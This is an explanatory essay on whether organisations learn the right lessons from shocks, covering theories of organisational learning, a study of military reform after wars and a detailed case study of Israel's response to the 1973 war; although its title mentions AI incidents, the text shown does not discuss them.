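# Do organisations learn the right lessons from shocks? Military reform after defeat and the response to serious AI incidents

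## What would it mean for an organisation to learn the right lesson?

Researchers in several fields study what armies, companies and public agencies change after a serious failure. Political scientists and military historians study lost battles, while sociologists and management scholars study industrial accidents and everyday business errors. Serious incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) have recently added a new kind of case. After a costly failure, an organisation can rethink how it works or put more money and effort into what it already does, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which it has done.

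### Shock, doctrine and capability

A *shock* is a sudden, costly failure that outsiders can see, such as a lost battle, an air crash, or an AI system doing serious damage. An army can lose soldiers to a bad habit for years without anybody beyond the barracks noticing, but a lost battle draws in ministers, newspapers and bereaved families, who all have views on what should happen next. Some scholars also define a shock by its effects. In Theo Farrell's work on military change, as summarised in *Adapting to improve* (Wiltenburg, 2024), an external shock undermines an organisation's existing norms and so opens the way to a new culture, as defeat in the Second World War did in Germany and Japan. But whether a failure has that effect is what we want to find out, so the definition should leave it open.

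*Doctrine* is an organisation's shared, taught account of how it does its main work. An army's doctrine describes how it fights. Homan (2008) defines doctrine as "what we believe about the best way to do things" and traces the word to teaching. NATO's definition, which the US naval officer Shannon Wells quotes, makes doctrine authoritative but leaves room for judgement in applying it. Wells adds that doctrine gives commanders the "how" of an operation and not the "what" or the "why". Companies have doctrines too, though they rarely use the word. One example is a software firm's settled view of when a product is ready to ship, which new staff learn in their first months.

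The official meaning of *capability* is wide. NATO (2025) defines it as the ability to create an effect, and counts doctrine among the ingredients, alongside training, equipment, personnel and several others. That suits planners, who have to deliver all the ingredients together, but it obscures the distinction between buying things and rethinking how to use them. Defining capability more narrowly, as the equipment, people and money with which an organisation carries out its doctrine, keeps that distinction clear.

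The terms for change are even less settled, and Wiltenburg notes that scholars have never properly defined "innovation" or "adaptation". The most useful definitions are Farrell's, which Tom Dyson quotes in *The Military as a Learning Organisation*. Adaptation is "change to tactics, techniques or existing technologies to improve operational performance", while innovation is a major change that an army establishes in new doctrine, structure or technology. The two lie on a continuum. Units sometimes change their methods substantially without the army revising its doctrine, which some writers call "advanced adaptation".

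*Doctrinal reform* is narrower than innovation. It is a change in how an organisation works that it writes down, trains people in and rewards. An army that buys its first armed drones and flies them on the missions its helicopters used to fly has innovated by Farrell's definition, since the technology is new, but it has not changed its doctrine.

### Single-loop and double-loop learning

An old objection is that only people learn, so speaking of a learning army is a category mistake, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term. The best-known reply is *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, by the American scholars Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. They accept that individuals do the inquiring, but say they do it on the organisation's behalf, and that the organisation has learned only when the result enters its records, routines and shared assumptions. A new understanding held only by a few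 "carriers" is lost when they leave.

Their main distinction is between two depths of correction. In *single-loop learning*, people notice that an outcome is outside the accepted range and change their methods to bring it back, but keep the values and norms that set the range. For example, a quality inspector reports a defective part to the engineers, who adjust the production process. In *double-loop learning*, people change the norms themselves. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) uses the example of a thermostat. Switching the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would require a thermostat that could also check whether 68 degrees is the right setting.

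Argyris thought nearly all learning in organisations is single-loop, and that errors become much harder to correct when doing so means re-examining objectives or getting somebody into trouble. One of his cases is a large newspaper whose senior managers treated each other as rivals. Most of them believed a clearer structure and a tighter financial reporting system would fix the problem. Argyris doubted it, but helped them get the technical advice they wanted. A year later some errors were gone, but the harder ones were hidden in the new financial system, and even the managers who had most opposed tackling the rivalry admitted it was no weaker.

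Dyson, Tull and van der Vorm (2025), in *Battlefield knowledge and barracks reality*, apply the distinction to armies but define double-loop learning slightly differently. They count a fundamental change in an army's rules, routines and practices as double-loop, whereas Argyris and Schön would also ask whether its values had changed. They also allow for intermediate cases, such as officer training that changes long before doctrine does. Argyris and Schön say explicitly that double-loop learning can produce norms worse than the old ones, and that only a close look at the particular change can show whether it has.

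### Four responses to one defeat

In an invented battle, an army sends a hundred tanks up a valley without infantry. Enemy soldiers lying in the orchards on either side destroy sixty of them with guided missiles, and the tank crews, looking through narrow sights, never find the attackers. An inquiry traces the losses to the army's manual, under which tank units advance quickly and the infantry catches up later.

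The army might change nothing beyond replacing the sixty tanks and dismissing the brigade commander. The dismissal can look very much like a response, but Argyris and Schön list scapegoating among the learned habits that keep organisations from learning anything else.

The invented army might do *more of the same*, enlarging or improving its existing capabilities without changing its doctrine. It buys three hundred tanks with thicker armour and better sights, and doubles the hours of gunnery practice. Israel mainly responded to the 1973 war in this way. According to *Why Do Militaries Struggle to Learn?* (Raveh, 2016), the French army did the same in response to another country's defeat. After Germany overran Poland in September 1939, the French had months to develop a mobile defence, but they strengthened the Maginot Line, their belt of border fortifications. Adaptation can go along with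 more of the same. The invented army's crews learn to fire smoke and reverse into cover, which saves lives, but the tanks still go up the valley alone.

Or the army reforms its doctrine to address the cause. It rewrites the manual so that infantry moves with the tanks and clears the orchards, has the two train together every month, and promotes the officers who are good at it. It may well buy armoured carriers so that the infantry can keep up, and here the purchase serves the new doctrine.

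The last possibility is a doctrinal reform that does not fit. The generals decide that missiles have made tanks obsolete. They rebuild the army around trenches and long-range artillery, write new manuals, retrain everyone and promote gunners. The change is deep and sincere, but it leaves the army unable to take a valley.

More of the same is sometimes the right lesson. If the manual had already required infantry to ride beside the tanks, but the infantry had stayed behind because half its carriers had broken down, the right lesson would be to buy carriers and hire mechanics. The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises a 2010 article in which Farrell argues that better performance in war may need only minor changes or none, and often comes from carrying out existing routines more thoroughly. Real responses also mix the types. After his party lost the 2006 congressional elections, President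 George W. Bush sent more troops to Iraq. The reinforcement alone was more of the same, but according to Wiltenburg, the extra troops gave General David Petraeus the means to carry out the counterinsurgency doctrine that his team had drafted.

### Why the right lesson is hard to recognise

All of this assumes that the inquiry got the cause right, and causes are usually disputed. After the battle in the valley, the tank corps would blame the missiles, the infantry would blame the tank corps, and both might blame the air force. The historian Shawn Woodford's *Learning From Defeat. Or Not* describes the Bartholomew Committee, which the British War Office set up under a retired general to draw lessons from the defeat in France in 1940. The committee worked quickly, and its recommendations varied in military merit and in how acceptable the army found them. Woodford comments that correct conclusions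 can still lead to wrong solutions. Raveh adds that the diagnosis itself can be biased, because commanders tend to adopt the account of a failure that matches what they already believed, and so they read past wars as confirming their present assumptions.

Chance makes the right lesson harder to identify. A general who chooses a plan of attack that succeeds four times in five over one that succeeds half the time has chosen well, but will still lose one battle in five. An army that abandons the plan because of that loss has learned something false. Success can also mislead. Argyris and Schön borrow the term "superstitious learning" from the organisation theorist James March for the belief that because one event followed another, the first caused the second. For example, managers might credit a new policy for profits that rose with the market.

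A business finds out fairly soon whether it has learned the right lesson, because it gets regular feedback from the market. Armies may wait decades between wars, and meanwhile, as Raveh points out, the enemy is drawing lessons too. The verdict on a reform can therefore depend on when it is judged. After Vietnam, the leaders of the US military put counterinsurgency aside, resolved to avoid such wars and prepared to fight a regular army in Europe. That decision looked wise in 1991, when a US-led coalition broke Iraq's regular army in about six weeks, but negligent by 2004, when American troops were facing insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan.

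### Three tests that need no hindsight

People who have to judge a reform while it is under way can ask three questions that do not depend on how the next war turns out.

One test of whether an organisation has learned the right lesson is whether the change it makes addresses the diagnosed cause. If an inquiry blamed the gap between tanks and infantry, monthly joint training would address that cause and thicker armour would not. The test works only if someone wrote down the diagnosis before anyone proposed the remedy, ideally someone who does not stand to gain from the remedy. Even then, it cannot detect a wrong diagnosis.

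A change is more likely to be serious if it makes the organisation give up something it values. Money is a poor measure of this, since a shock often brings money in, and Raveh observes that senior officers favour the kinds of learning that win their service resources and influence. The tank corps in the example values its independence, its speed and the careers that go with them, and joint training with the infantry would take these away. If every branch comes out as large and as free as before, they would probably have been happy to make the change anyway. Sacrifice is evidence only of seriousness, because some correct fixes require little of it, and the army that gave up its tanks made a large sacrifice by mistake.

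Learning a lesson means, in part, that the change lasts after public attention fades. Five years on, an observer can check whether tanks and infantry still exercise together, whether officers who do it well still get promoted, and whether the training survived the first round of budget cuts. A published manual is weak evidence of lasting change. One lesson of Britain's long campaign against insurgents in Malaya was that a fair and honest police force wins the trust of the population. Yet Raveh recounts how Field Marshal Harding, commanding in Cyprus in the 1950s, relied on a brutal and corrupt one. The army published doctrine that drew on these campaigns in 1963 and 1969, but in Raveh's account the commanders who went into Northern Ireland in 1969 had not changed their basic idea of how to manage such a conflict.

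### From a lesson on paper to a lesson learned

Armed forces have a formal procedure for closing that gap, which is broadly to collect observations, analyse them, recommend a remedy, implement it and spread the result. NATO's *Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022) sets out the alliance's version, based on the principle that a lesson "is not learned until something changes in the way we operate".

In the invented army, a platoon commander reports that the tanks lost sight of the infantry within minutes. Analysts compare that report with others and trace the problem to its root cause, the manual's rule about speed. They then recommend a remedy and name the authority with the power to order it. NATO calls this a *lesson identified*, and many lessons get no further. The authority can merely "note" the lesson, which sends it to an archive where nobody can retrieve it without the database managers'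 help. Or it can approve the remedy, in which case it must commit resources and give a particular body the job. Implementation follows, with the new rule, new exercises and, where necessary, a validation, such as a trial to see whether fewer tanks get hit. NATO counts a *lesson learned* only when performance has improved.

NATO's sequence puts spreading the lesson last, but a brigade about to fight needs the warning long before the new manual exists. The handbook includes a shortened procedure for such cases. However, a fix that spreads quickly by word of mouth between units can help everyone at the front and never reach the training schools. Dyson calls this an "adaptation trap", in which individuals and groups learn but the army does not. The German army in the First World War and the British Eighth Army in the Second both had working systems for gathering lessons, but they closed when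 the campaigns ended. NATO members set up permanent systems only from the early 2000s.

Researchers disagree about whether the permanent systems do much good. Farrell has argued that they reinforce existing routines and discourage new ideas. Dyson replies that it is too early to write them off, and cites research on the Israeli army which found that improvisation in the field led smoothly to changes in doctrine and training. The Dutch experience partly supports the sceptics. The Netherlands set up a lessons branch in 2005 along NATO lines, but Dyson and colleagues conclude that the army adopted the process only administratively. The procedure existed, but officers typically did lessons work on top of another job, which gave them an easy excuse not to write a report if they doubted that anyone further along the chain would act on it.

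## Do armies reform after a defeat, and who decides what changes?

In *A “See You Soon” To Arms*, the political scientist Pedro Accorsi (2023) counted the changes countries made to their armed forces after fighting another country and identified who led each change. Three-quarters of the countries changed something, and losers changed more than winners. Most of the changes were to the size of the forces or to the chain of command. Far fewer countries changed their doctrine, meaning the way they fight, and officers usually led those changes.

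### What counts as a reform

Accorsi took the wars between states since 1935 from the Correlates of War dataset, a standard list of wars. He kept countries that had suffered more than a hundred casualties and removed those for which the question made little sense, such as Germany and Japan in 1945, whose occupiers controlled their armed forces for years. That is reasonable, but it leaves out the two best-known examples of defeat remaking a country's forces. He drew half of the remaining 124 cases at random and later added ten, for a total of 72. Each case is one country after one war, so India appears twice, after losing to China in 1962 and after beating Pakistan in 1999. For each case he wrote a report, usually several pages long, explaining his judgements and citing the histories he used.

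He takes his definition of reform from Suzanne Nielsen, who studied the US Army's recovery after Vietnam. She defines it as a significant new or improved programme or policy meant to correct an identified deficiency. In practice he counts changes as small as letting the army conscript people with criminal records and as large as abolishing conscription. He sorted the reforms into four kinds and recorded whether civilians or officers had led each reform.

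| Kind of reform | Example | Cases (of 72) | Share led by civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force structure: size, budget, units | Iraq doubles its forces in the 1970s | 48 | 64% |
| Organisation: who commands and decides | Colombia sets up a general command in the 1950s | 39 | 77% |
| Recruitment: who serves and for how long | The United States ends conscription in 1973 | 24 | 63% |
| Doctrine: how the forces fight | India adopts its "Cold Start" doctrine after the 1999 war | 20 | 20% |

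An army that responds to a war by growing is doing more of the same, and the gap between 48 for force structure and 20 for doctrine suggests that this is the more common response. The comparison is only suggestive, because the force-structure figure also includes cuts, such as China's dismissal of a million soldiers in the early 1980s, and reorganisations that may have served a new doctrine. The doctrine figure is probably generous, because Accorsi counted any explicit change he found in the sources, or a broad shift visible in manuals, exercises or purchases, without requiring evidence that the army went on to train and promote people by the new doctrine.

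The data also cover only countries that had just fought a war. Armies change their budgets, units and recruiting rules in peacetime too, so without a comparison group of countries at peace, nobody can say how much of the 75 per cent the wars produced. Accorsi's examples of recruitment reform include the US decision, in the years after 2010, to let openly gay soldiers serve, a real change that had little to do with lessons from the battlefield.

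### Defeat, victory and the cost of the war

To find which factors were associated with reform, Accorsi counted how many of the four kinds of reform each country had made. He then used regression, which estimates how much each factor matters while holding the others constant. The factors included the result of the war, the country's battle deaths, its wealth and population, how democratic it was, and how far from home it fought. The models cover 71 of the 72 cases.

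The model predicts 2.09 kinds of reform after a defeat and 1.17 after a victory. Countries that fought to a draw reformed about as much as losers, so it may be more accurate to say that victory discourages reform than that defeat provokes it. Accorsi argues that victory hides an army's weaknesses, persuades people that enemies will now stay away, and leaves politicians unwilling to use their influence to fix a force that everyone is cheering. El Salvador held parades for its soldiers after beating Honduras in 1969. Israel changed almost nothing after 1967, although reports had pointed to failures of intelligence and readiness. Victory does not always have this effect. India set up a review committee three days after winning the 1999 war, because the fighting had gone worse than its leaders expected.

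Battle deaths also predicted reform. The predicted number of reforms rises from 1.5 to 2.1 when a country's deaths in a war rise from about 700 to nearly 15,000. Accorsi treats deaths as a measure of destruction and argues that rebuilding makes change cheaper, because an army that has lost 95 per cent of its tanks has to buy new ones anyway and can choose ones that suit a doctrine it already preferred. That is plausible, and Norway's rebuilding of its forces after the Second World War looks like an example. But deaths also measure how much a war hurt the public, and a shocked public might press for reform even if every tank had survived, so the figures cannot separate the two explanations.

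The ratio of enemy losses to a country's own losses, which scholars often use to measure how well an army fought, did not predict reform. Mass desertion, another sign of an army in trouble, predicted more reforms when Accorsi looked at it alone, but not once he accounted for the other factors. So countries seem to have responded to a war's result and cost, but not detectably to how well their armies fought, which a reformer would most want to know.

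When Accorsi looked only at whether a country had made any reform, victory and battle deaths were each associated with reform in the same direction as before, though the evidence on victory weakened after he added the other factors.

### From blame to reform

Earlier scholars tended to credit military change either to politicians or to officers. Accorsi argues that who drives change depends on which group comes out of the war politically stronger, which in turn depends largely on whom the public blames.

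In his account, politicians want to lead reforms because voters care about security after a war, because money saved on the army can go to schools or supporters, and because they want soldiers to obey them. Officers want to lead reforms because reforms affect their budgets, careers and independence, and because they sincerely believe they know more about war than politicians do. Both sides know that whoever leads this reform will have a stronger claim to lead the next one.

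The war then changes how popular politicians and officers are. Accorsi expects the public to judge politicians for starting a war, for failing to start one that seemed necessary, or for staying in too long, and to judge officers for how the troops fought and behaved. The data partly support him. The estimated chance that the public held civilians responsible, for good or ill, was 43 per cent when their country had been attacked and 80 per cent when the civilians had chosen to fight. The estimated chance that the public blamed the military fell from 33 to 13 per cent as the loss ratio improved from seven enemy dead for every ten of its own to eight for every one. Mass desertion roughly doubled the chance of blame. But the public did not seem to make much allowance for the enemy's strength.

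Popularity matters because politicians and generals bargain. Generals who defy a popular government risk their reputation and their budget, and a coup against it is likely to fail. A despised government may need the army to stay in power, and will give it money and autonomy in return for support. Popularity can affect a reform even if the public doesn't follow the details. Accorsi imagines a president who wants to block a change in recruitment after a war that made heroes of the soldiers. The chief of staff threatens to resign and tell the newspapers that the president is endangering the country. The president gives way and the reform goes ahead, though no voter has thought about recruitment.

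Argentina had the opposite outcome. After its defeat in the Falklands in 1982, the public mainly blamed the armed forces, which had been running the country. Democracy returned, and later governments gave the president and the defence minister more power, weakened the separate services, and cut their personnel and budgets.

For each country that had made reforms, Accorsi calculated the percentage that civilians had led. The predicted figure was 35% when blame or praise had favoured the military and 84% when it had favoured civilians. This difference held up after he accounted for how firmly civilians had controlled the army before the war, but that earlier control mattered about as much as blame did. The predicted figure was 38% for a country with fairly weak civilian control and 82% for one with fairly strong control. Having an officer as defence minister when the war began lowered it from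 80% to 46%.

Accorsi's favourite example of a politician who gained power over his army is President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt, but it fits only half of the theory. After the defeat of 1967 Nasser offered to resign, crowds filled the streets to keep him, and he used their support to take control of the army and reform it. Yet Nasser had closed a vital strait to Israeli ships, and by one account told colleagues that doing so made war certain. If the public judged politicians by their responsibility for starting wars, as the theory holds, it should have turned on him. Accorsi fairly points out that his theory deals in probabilities, but Egypt shows that a leader's appeal can outweigh his responsibility for a war.

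Nothing in the process of reform after a defeat favours the people who have understood the failure. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Americans blamed President George W. Bush, whose approval ratings averaged 62 per cent in his first term and 37 per cent in his second. Trust in the military reached record highs, although the military had been poorly prepared to fight insurgents. Accorsi argues that this left the army free to decide for itself what it had done wrong.

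Officers have the most influence over doctrine, because few civilians can argue with them about tactics. In the late 1970s the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, chose an academic, Lynn Davis, to lead a review of military strategy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, attacked the study as full of "shortcomings and inadequacies". Brown later said they did so largely because Davis was a civilian, an academic and a woman. Civilians have more influence on subjects where they have their own experts. Economists helped win the argument for ending the US draft against the army's wishes, whereas the army wrote its 1976 doctrine without civilian help. The data include only 20 doctrinal reforms, so it is hard to tell whether blaming the generals gives civilians more say over doctrine or only over other matters.

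### How solid are the numbers?

Accorsi's results on who leads reform rest on 54 cases, because countries that reformed nothing have no score. His fullest model uses thirteen variables, which leaves about four cases for each, and statisticians usually want at least ten. The link with blame also appears in his simplest models, so it probably doesn't come from including so many variables. The direction of the link is more reliable than the exact figures of 35 and 84.

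Accorsi did all the coding himself, knowing what he hoped to find. Choosing most of the cases at random prevented him from picking convenient wars, but his hopes could still have affected how he read each one. Deciding whom a country blamed is a matter of judgement, particularly for a dictatorship decades ago. He relied on the consensus of historians and other experts, and where he found no consensus, on polls or other direct evidence. He says the answer was usually clear. Having a second person code a sample of the cases would be an easy way to check his coding.

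One of his coding rules is a bigger problem. If officers proposed a reform and civilians approved it, he counted it as civilian only if he found evidence that the civilians could safely have refused. If a popular government that could have refused and a weak one that dared not both approved the same army plan for larger divisions, the reform would count as civilian in the first case and military in the second. Blame is supposed to affect political strength, so the rule builds part of the predicted result into the measurement. The rule doesn't affect reforms that civilians proposed, and it may account for only some of the gap, but it biases the results toward the theory.

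Causation may also run the other way, because a leader who is already strong can decide who gets the blame. After China's poor showing against Vietnam in 1979, Deng Xiaoping blamed "ossified thinking" in the army and used the episode to replace senior commanders and cut the military budget. The blame helped him, but he had also helped shape public opinion about who was at fault. Accorsi accepts that he cannot rule this out. He coded blame from the period between the war and the reforms, and accounted for the level of civilian control before the war, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

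Accorsi's November 2025 CV lists a book on the politics of post-war reforms as work in progress, but no journal article based on this dataset.

### Are reforms better when civilians lead them?

The dataset scores harmful reforms the same as helpful ones, so counting reforms cannot show whether they were the right ones. After conquering Ethiopia, for example, Italy made its infantry divisions smaller, which left them weaker in the Second World War.

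Accorsi assumes that reforms turn out better, on average, when civilians take part. His main reason is that armies, like other organisations, protect their budgets, their independence and their preferred kinds of work. He cites the British Army, which resisted spending on military medicine after three wars that gave it reason to learn the value of that medicine. He also contrasts successful reforms in Egypt, Finland and Azerbaijan, where civilians were active, with failures in Italy and Uganda, which he attributes to leaving matters to the military. He chose these examples to illustrate his argument, so they are not a test of it.

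He also gives counterexamples to his own argument. After the Korean War, the Chinese commander Peng Dehuai wanted a professional army trained for modern combined operations, while Mao Zedong preferred political education and a doctrine of "men over arms". In Syria after 1967, the army wanted to prepare to fight Israel, while the ruling party wanted to continue its revolution. In both countries, the officers arguably learned more from the war than the political leaders did. Civilians may help mainly when they want an effective army, and a ruler who fears a coup or is focused on a revolution may have other priorities.

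Israel is harder to classify. Its army led most of the reforms after 1973, and the country became safer. Accorsi attributes this partly to luck, since Israel's generals could not have known that Egypt would soon offer peace. That is fair, but by the same reasoning the bad outcomes in his other cases do not show that the generals made bad decisions.

The assumption could be tested by comparing how countries fought in their next war. If countries where civilians led the reforms fought no better than those where officers did, allowing for wealth and the strength of the enemy, the case for civilian leadership would be much weaker. Accorsi says he has not tested this systematically. Egypt, Syria, Israel, India and Pakistan all fought again within about a decade of an earlier war, which would provide enough cases for a small comparison.

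## Why did Israel answer the 1973 war mainly by enlarging its army?

Egypt and Israel fought in June 1967 and again in October 1973, so the second war tested what each had learned from the first. Israel won the 1967 war in six days, capturing Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. Egypt reformed its armed forces after the defeat, including their intelligence and chain of command, as Accorsi recounts. In 1973 its soldiers crossed the Suez Canal and broke through the Bar-Lev Line, the Israeli fortifications on the far bank. They fought much better than in 1967, but they also had the advantage of surprise, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reforms.

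### What victory left alone

The 1967 war had caught Israel off guard too. Its intelligence officers had assumed that President Nasser would not start a war while eight of his best brigades were fighting in Yemen. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, told the general staff afterwards that Israel had misread Nasser's intentions and hesitated too long. Because Israel won, nobody demanded an inquiry. The small changes it did make reduced its readiness. It cut the annual call-up of reservists from sixty days to thirty, closed its war college, and in 1973 shortened conscription for men from 36 months to 33.

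Israel also spent heavily on the weapons that had won the 1967 war. Defence spending rose from 6.4 per cent of GDP in 1966 to 24.7 per cent in 1970. The number of combat aircraft almost doubled between 1967 and 1972, and the general staff gave tanks more weight in the budget. Israel was therefore already expanding the kinds of forces it relied on before the 1973 war, in response to a victory.

Israel's commanders had become very sure of themselves. Shortly before the 1973 war, a reliable source reported that Syria was about to attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the number of Israeli tanks on the Golan Heights to 100, which he said "ought to be enough" against an estimated 800 Syrian tanks.

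### The surprise of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Once the reserves arrived, Israel pushed the Syrians back, crossed the Suez Canal and encircled an Egyptian army. More than 2,800 Israelis died in the war.

The government set up an inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) gave three reasons why Military Intelligence had not seen the attack coming. Its officers clung to what they called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had the air power to hit Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The director, Eli Zeira, had promised the army that he could always give enough warning to call up the reserves, and the army had built its defence plans on that promise. When warnings arrived,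 his analysts mistook the huge Egyptian deployment for an exercise and the Syrian one for a defensive measure.

Zeira finally warned at about 4.30 on the morning of the attack that it would begin at 18.00. It began at about 14.00. The commission also found that the army had no detailed plan for its standing forces to hold both fronts alone. Only the research branch of Military Intelligence assessed intelligence for the government, so ministers had no second opinion.

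### An army twice the size

The army concluded that it needed to be much bigger. Accorsi collected the figures below from several military histories, so some are ranges.

| | 1973 | 1982–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Active personnel | 75,000–100,000 | 172,000 |
| Tanks | 1,200–2,000 | 3,600–3,800 |
| Armoured brigades | 11 | 33 |
| Independent artillery brigades | 0 | 15 |
| Infantry and paratroop brigades | 13 | 27, including 12 territorial |

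To find the soldiers, the army tightened its rules on exemption from service, opened more jobs to women and began conscripting people with criminal records. Reservists served about 45 days a year, and officers up to 60. Defence spending rose from about 10 per cent of GDP before 1966 to an average of 19.7 per cent in 1967–72 and 30.9 per cent in 1973–75. The last figure overstates the lasting increase because it includes the cost of the war and of replacing what was lost. But spending stayed high, and it rose by 66 per cent under the government that held office from 1977 to 1983.

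Doctrine changed much less. The army still aimed to strike early, move fast and win quickly on the enemy's territory. Most officers thought that the failures of 1973 were local, or that commanders had applied a sound doctrine badly. Two colonels who disagreed, Yaakov Hasdai and Emanuel Wald, suffered for it. The political scientist Zeev Maoz, whose history of Israeli security policy Accorsi draws on, thought the changes in ground warfare were marginal improvements in technique and technology. In his view, the army's overall approach to fighting on land had not changed much by 1982.

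Israel did the same with intelligence. It put most of the new money into collecting information, although it had collected plenty before the war and its analysts had misread it.

Uri Bar-Joseph (2008), in *Lessons not learned*, attributes much of Israel's focus on enlarging its army to a poor diagnosis of the war. He argues that none of the military or civilian bodies that took part ever investigated it thoroughly and professionally, so many of the lessons rested on intuition. Policymakers believed that Israel had not been strong enough in 1973. They paid too little attention to how badly the lack of warning had crippled the army in the first days, when most of its soldiers were still at home, and to the fact that late mobilisation needs a different remedy from a shortage of tanks.

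Experts still disagree about what caused Israel's early defeats. According to *Strategic surprise or fundamental flaws?*, most people in the first decade after the war blamed the lack of warning, while many experts later blamed poor preparation. In a 1987 report to the chief of staff, Wald argued that the Agranat Commission's narrow remit had helped to fix the blame on intelligence officers and politicians, leaving deeper faults in doctrine and in the quality of commanders largely unexamined.

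### A prime minister who could not say no

Prime Minister Golda Meir told newspaper editors in October 1973 that the matter was too serious to settle by removing a few people from their posts, according to Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*. The following April, the Agranat Commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and several other officers. It also recommended institutional changes, but the removals drew the most attention. The commission cleared Meir and Dayan because it found that they had reasonably relied on their military advisers. Within days, a CIA (1974) bulletin predicted that critics would accuse the commission of avoiding the question of political responsibility and making the army a scapegoat.

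The public mostly blamed the politicians. The share of Israelis who wanted Meir as prime minister fell from 65.2 per cent before the war to 21.5 per cent by February 1974. At military funerals, grieving relatives shouted "murderer" at Dayan. After the report cleared both Meir and Dayan, the protests grew, and Meir announced her resignation within about a week.

The army came out of the dispute over blame better than the politicians did, which in Accorsi's theory of blame should give it more say over reform. The officers held responsible had left quickly, while the argument about the ministers continued. The rest of the army could point to its recovery on the battlefield. And because the United States and the Soviet Union had pressed for a ceasefire while Israeli troops were advancing, many people believed that politicians had denied the soldiers a complete victory.

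Meir's successor, Yitzhak Rabin, was a former chief of staff with no part in the failures of 1973. But he owed his job to a party vote, won by 298 to 254, and to hold the party together he had to make his defeated rival, Shimon Peres, defence minister. Peres had little control over the new chief of staff, Mordechai Gur. When Peres proposed that all the army's purchasing requests pass through his ministry, Gur objected and Peres dropped the idea.

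In 1976 Rabin tried to hold down the defence budget. Peres produced a letter from Gur warning that if the budget fell, the army would say publicly that it could not be held responsible for any disaster that followed. Peres got his increase and later confirmed the story, adding that "every defense minister fights for higher budgets". Parliament was little help to Rabin because it could not check the generals' estimates of what they needed. American aid also made it easier for Rabin to give in, though he disliked depending on it. The aid averaged 1.5 billion dollars a year in 1974–75, or 42 per cent of Israel's defence spending.

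Rabin later said that his decisions on defence would have been "entirely different" if his government had been stronger. Former prime ministers have an obvious reason to blame political weakness for their decisions, and Rabin wanted a stronger army and agreed with much of the expansion. His son and son-in-law were both commanding tank units in Sinai. Accorsi found no record of how much Rabin would have cut.

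Later events also complicate the idea that the army grew mainly because Rabin was a weak prime minister. In 1977 Menachem Begin won the first election that the Labour party had ever lost. His defence minister, Ezer Weizman, tried to cut nearly $200 million from the defence budget to slow inflation. Gur and the general staff objected and delayed until the cuts were dropped. Accorsi takes this as a sign that the army's influence had lasted. But many voters and ministers were still frightened after 1973 and may have wanted a very large army, in which case a stronger prime minister would have built one too.

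### What became of the Agranat recommendations

The commission wanted the government to hear more than one opinion on whether war was coming. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) lists four recommendations on intelligence: the prime minister should have an intelligence adviser from outside the army; the Foreign Ministry's research unit should be strengthened and take charge of political analysis; Mossad, the foreign intelligence agency, should have its own analysts; and Military Intelligence should confine itself to military questions. A committee had already recommended the adviser and the stronger research unit in 1963, with little result.

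Israel carried out the intelligence reforms that added something but mostly neglected the one that would have taken something away. Mossad and the Foreign Ministry got research units, but according to JPPI's *Israel's Intelligence Agencies and Military Need More Civilian Oversight*, this changed little because Military Intelligence was by far the biggest agency and had most of the satellites and other equipment. Military Intelligence also set up a unit to argue against its own assessments, under an Aramaic name that roughly means "the opposite is more likely". This was a real reform of method, but the dissenters worked for the organisation whose conclusions they were meant to challenge.

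The commission had also proposed a body to advise ministers on security independently of the army and the intelligence agencies. Israel did not create a National Security Council until 1999, and it had little influence. Accorsi attributes the delay mainly to the army, which saw such a council as a threat to its dominance. The evidence is clearest for the late 1970s, when Weizman tried to set up a small advisory staff in his ministry and the army stopped him.

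In the mid-1970s, the politicians seem to have been at least as responsible. Zvi Zamir, who ran Mossad during the war, blamed both Military Intelligence, for refusing to change, and the cabinet. According to Roll's summary of his memoir, Peres and the foreign minister, Yigal Allon, did not want Rabin to gain so much authority over intelligence, and Rabin did not think the matter worth a quarrel. Zamir was not a neutral witness, since his own agency stood to gain from the reform. But the director-general of Rabin's office recalled that Rabin openly opposed a national security council, which he thought unsuited to how Israeli governments worked.

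Bar-Joseph thinks that after the war the government put too much effort into reorganising the intelligence agencies and too little into other causes of the failure, such as how senior intelligence officers managed their staff and what they and ministers expected of each other. Zeira had treated his own judgement as final, and a new research unit elsewhere would not have changed that.

The commission also complained that nobody had defined who was in charge of the army. Parliament responded in 1976 by passing the Basic Law: The Army, which was only 81 words long. It put the army under the authority of the government and made the chief of staff subordinate to the defence minister, but did not mention the prime minister. Aharon Yariv, a minister who had once run Military Intelligence, wanted a longer and more precise bill, but most of the government preferred a vague one. The generals did not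 object. They had concluded from the commission's treatment of Elazar that politicians would blame them for failures of policy, so they wanted a larger share in making it.

The commission had also criticised the army's discipline. The state comptroller, Yitzhak Nebenzahl, examined a 1978 operation in southern Lebanon and found discipline the same as in 1973, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Nebenzahl had been a member of the commission and may have been a strict judge of how well the army had followed its advice.

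### The case for the bigger army

The army had learned in 1973 that warning could fail, and a larger standing force was a sensible precaution against that. Two armoured brigades had held the Golan Heights at the start of the war. Afterwards the army stationed well over a division there, with artillery and anti-tank weapons already in place. The commission had correctly found that the standing army had no proper plan to hold the line alone, and the larger force directly addressed that problem.

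The army also fixed the tactical problem behind its heavy tank losses. Before 1973 it had relied on tanks and aircraft, and in the war Egyptian infantry with guided missiles destroyed many tanks that advanced without support. Afterwards it bought armoured carriers so that infantry could keep up with the tanks, trained elite infantry units to fight alongside them, and gave combat engineers armoured vehicles. It fitted tanks with mortars and smoke projectors against missile crews, and Israel designed a new tank, the Merkava, based on the lessons of the war. Artillery became a major branch and took over some of the fire support that aircraft had failed to provide. Accorsi counts none of this as a change of doctrine, because the army's basic idea of how to win a war stayed the same. These changes are better described as adaptation, though the distinction is not sharp, since training infantry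 and tanks to fight together is much of what a new doctrine manual would have required.

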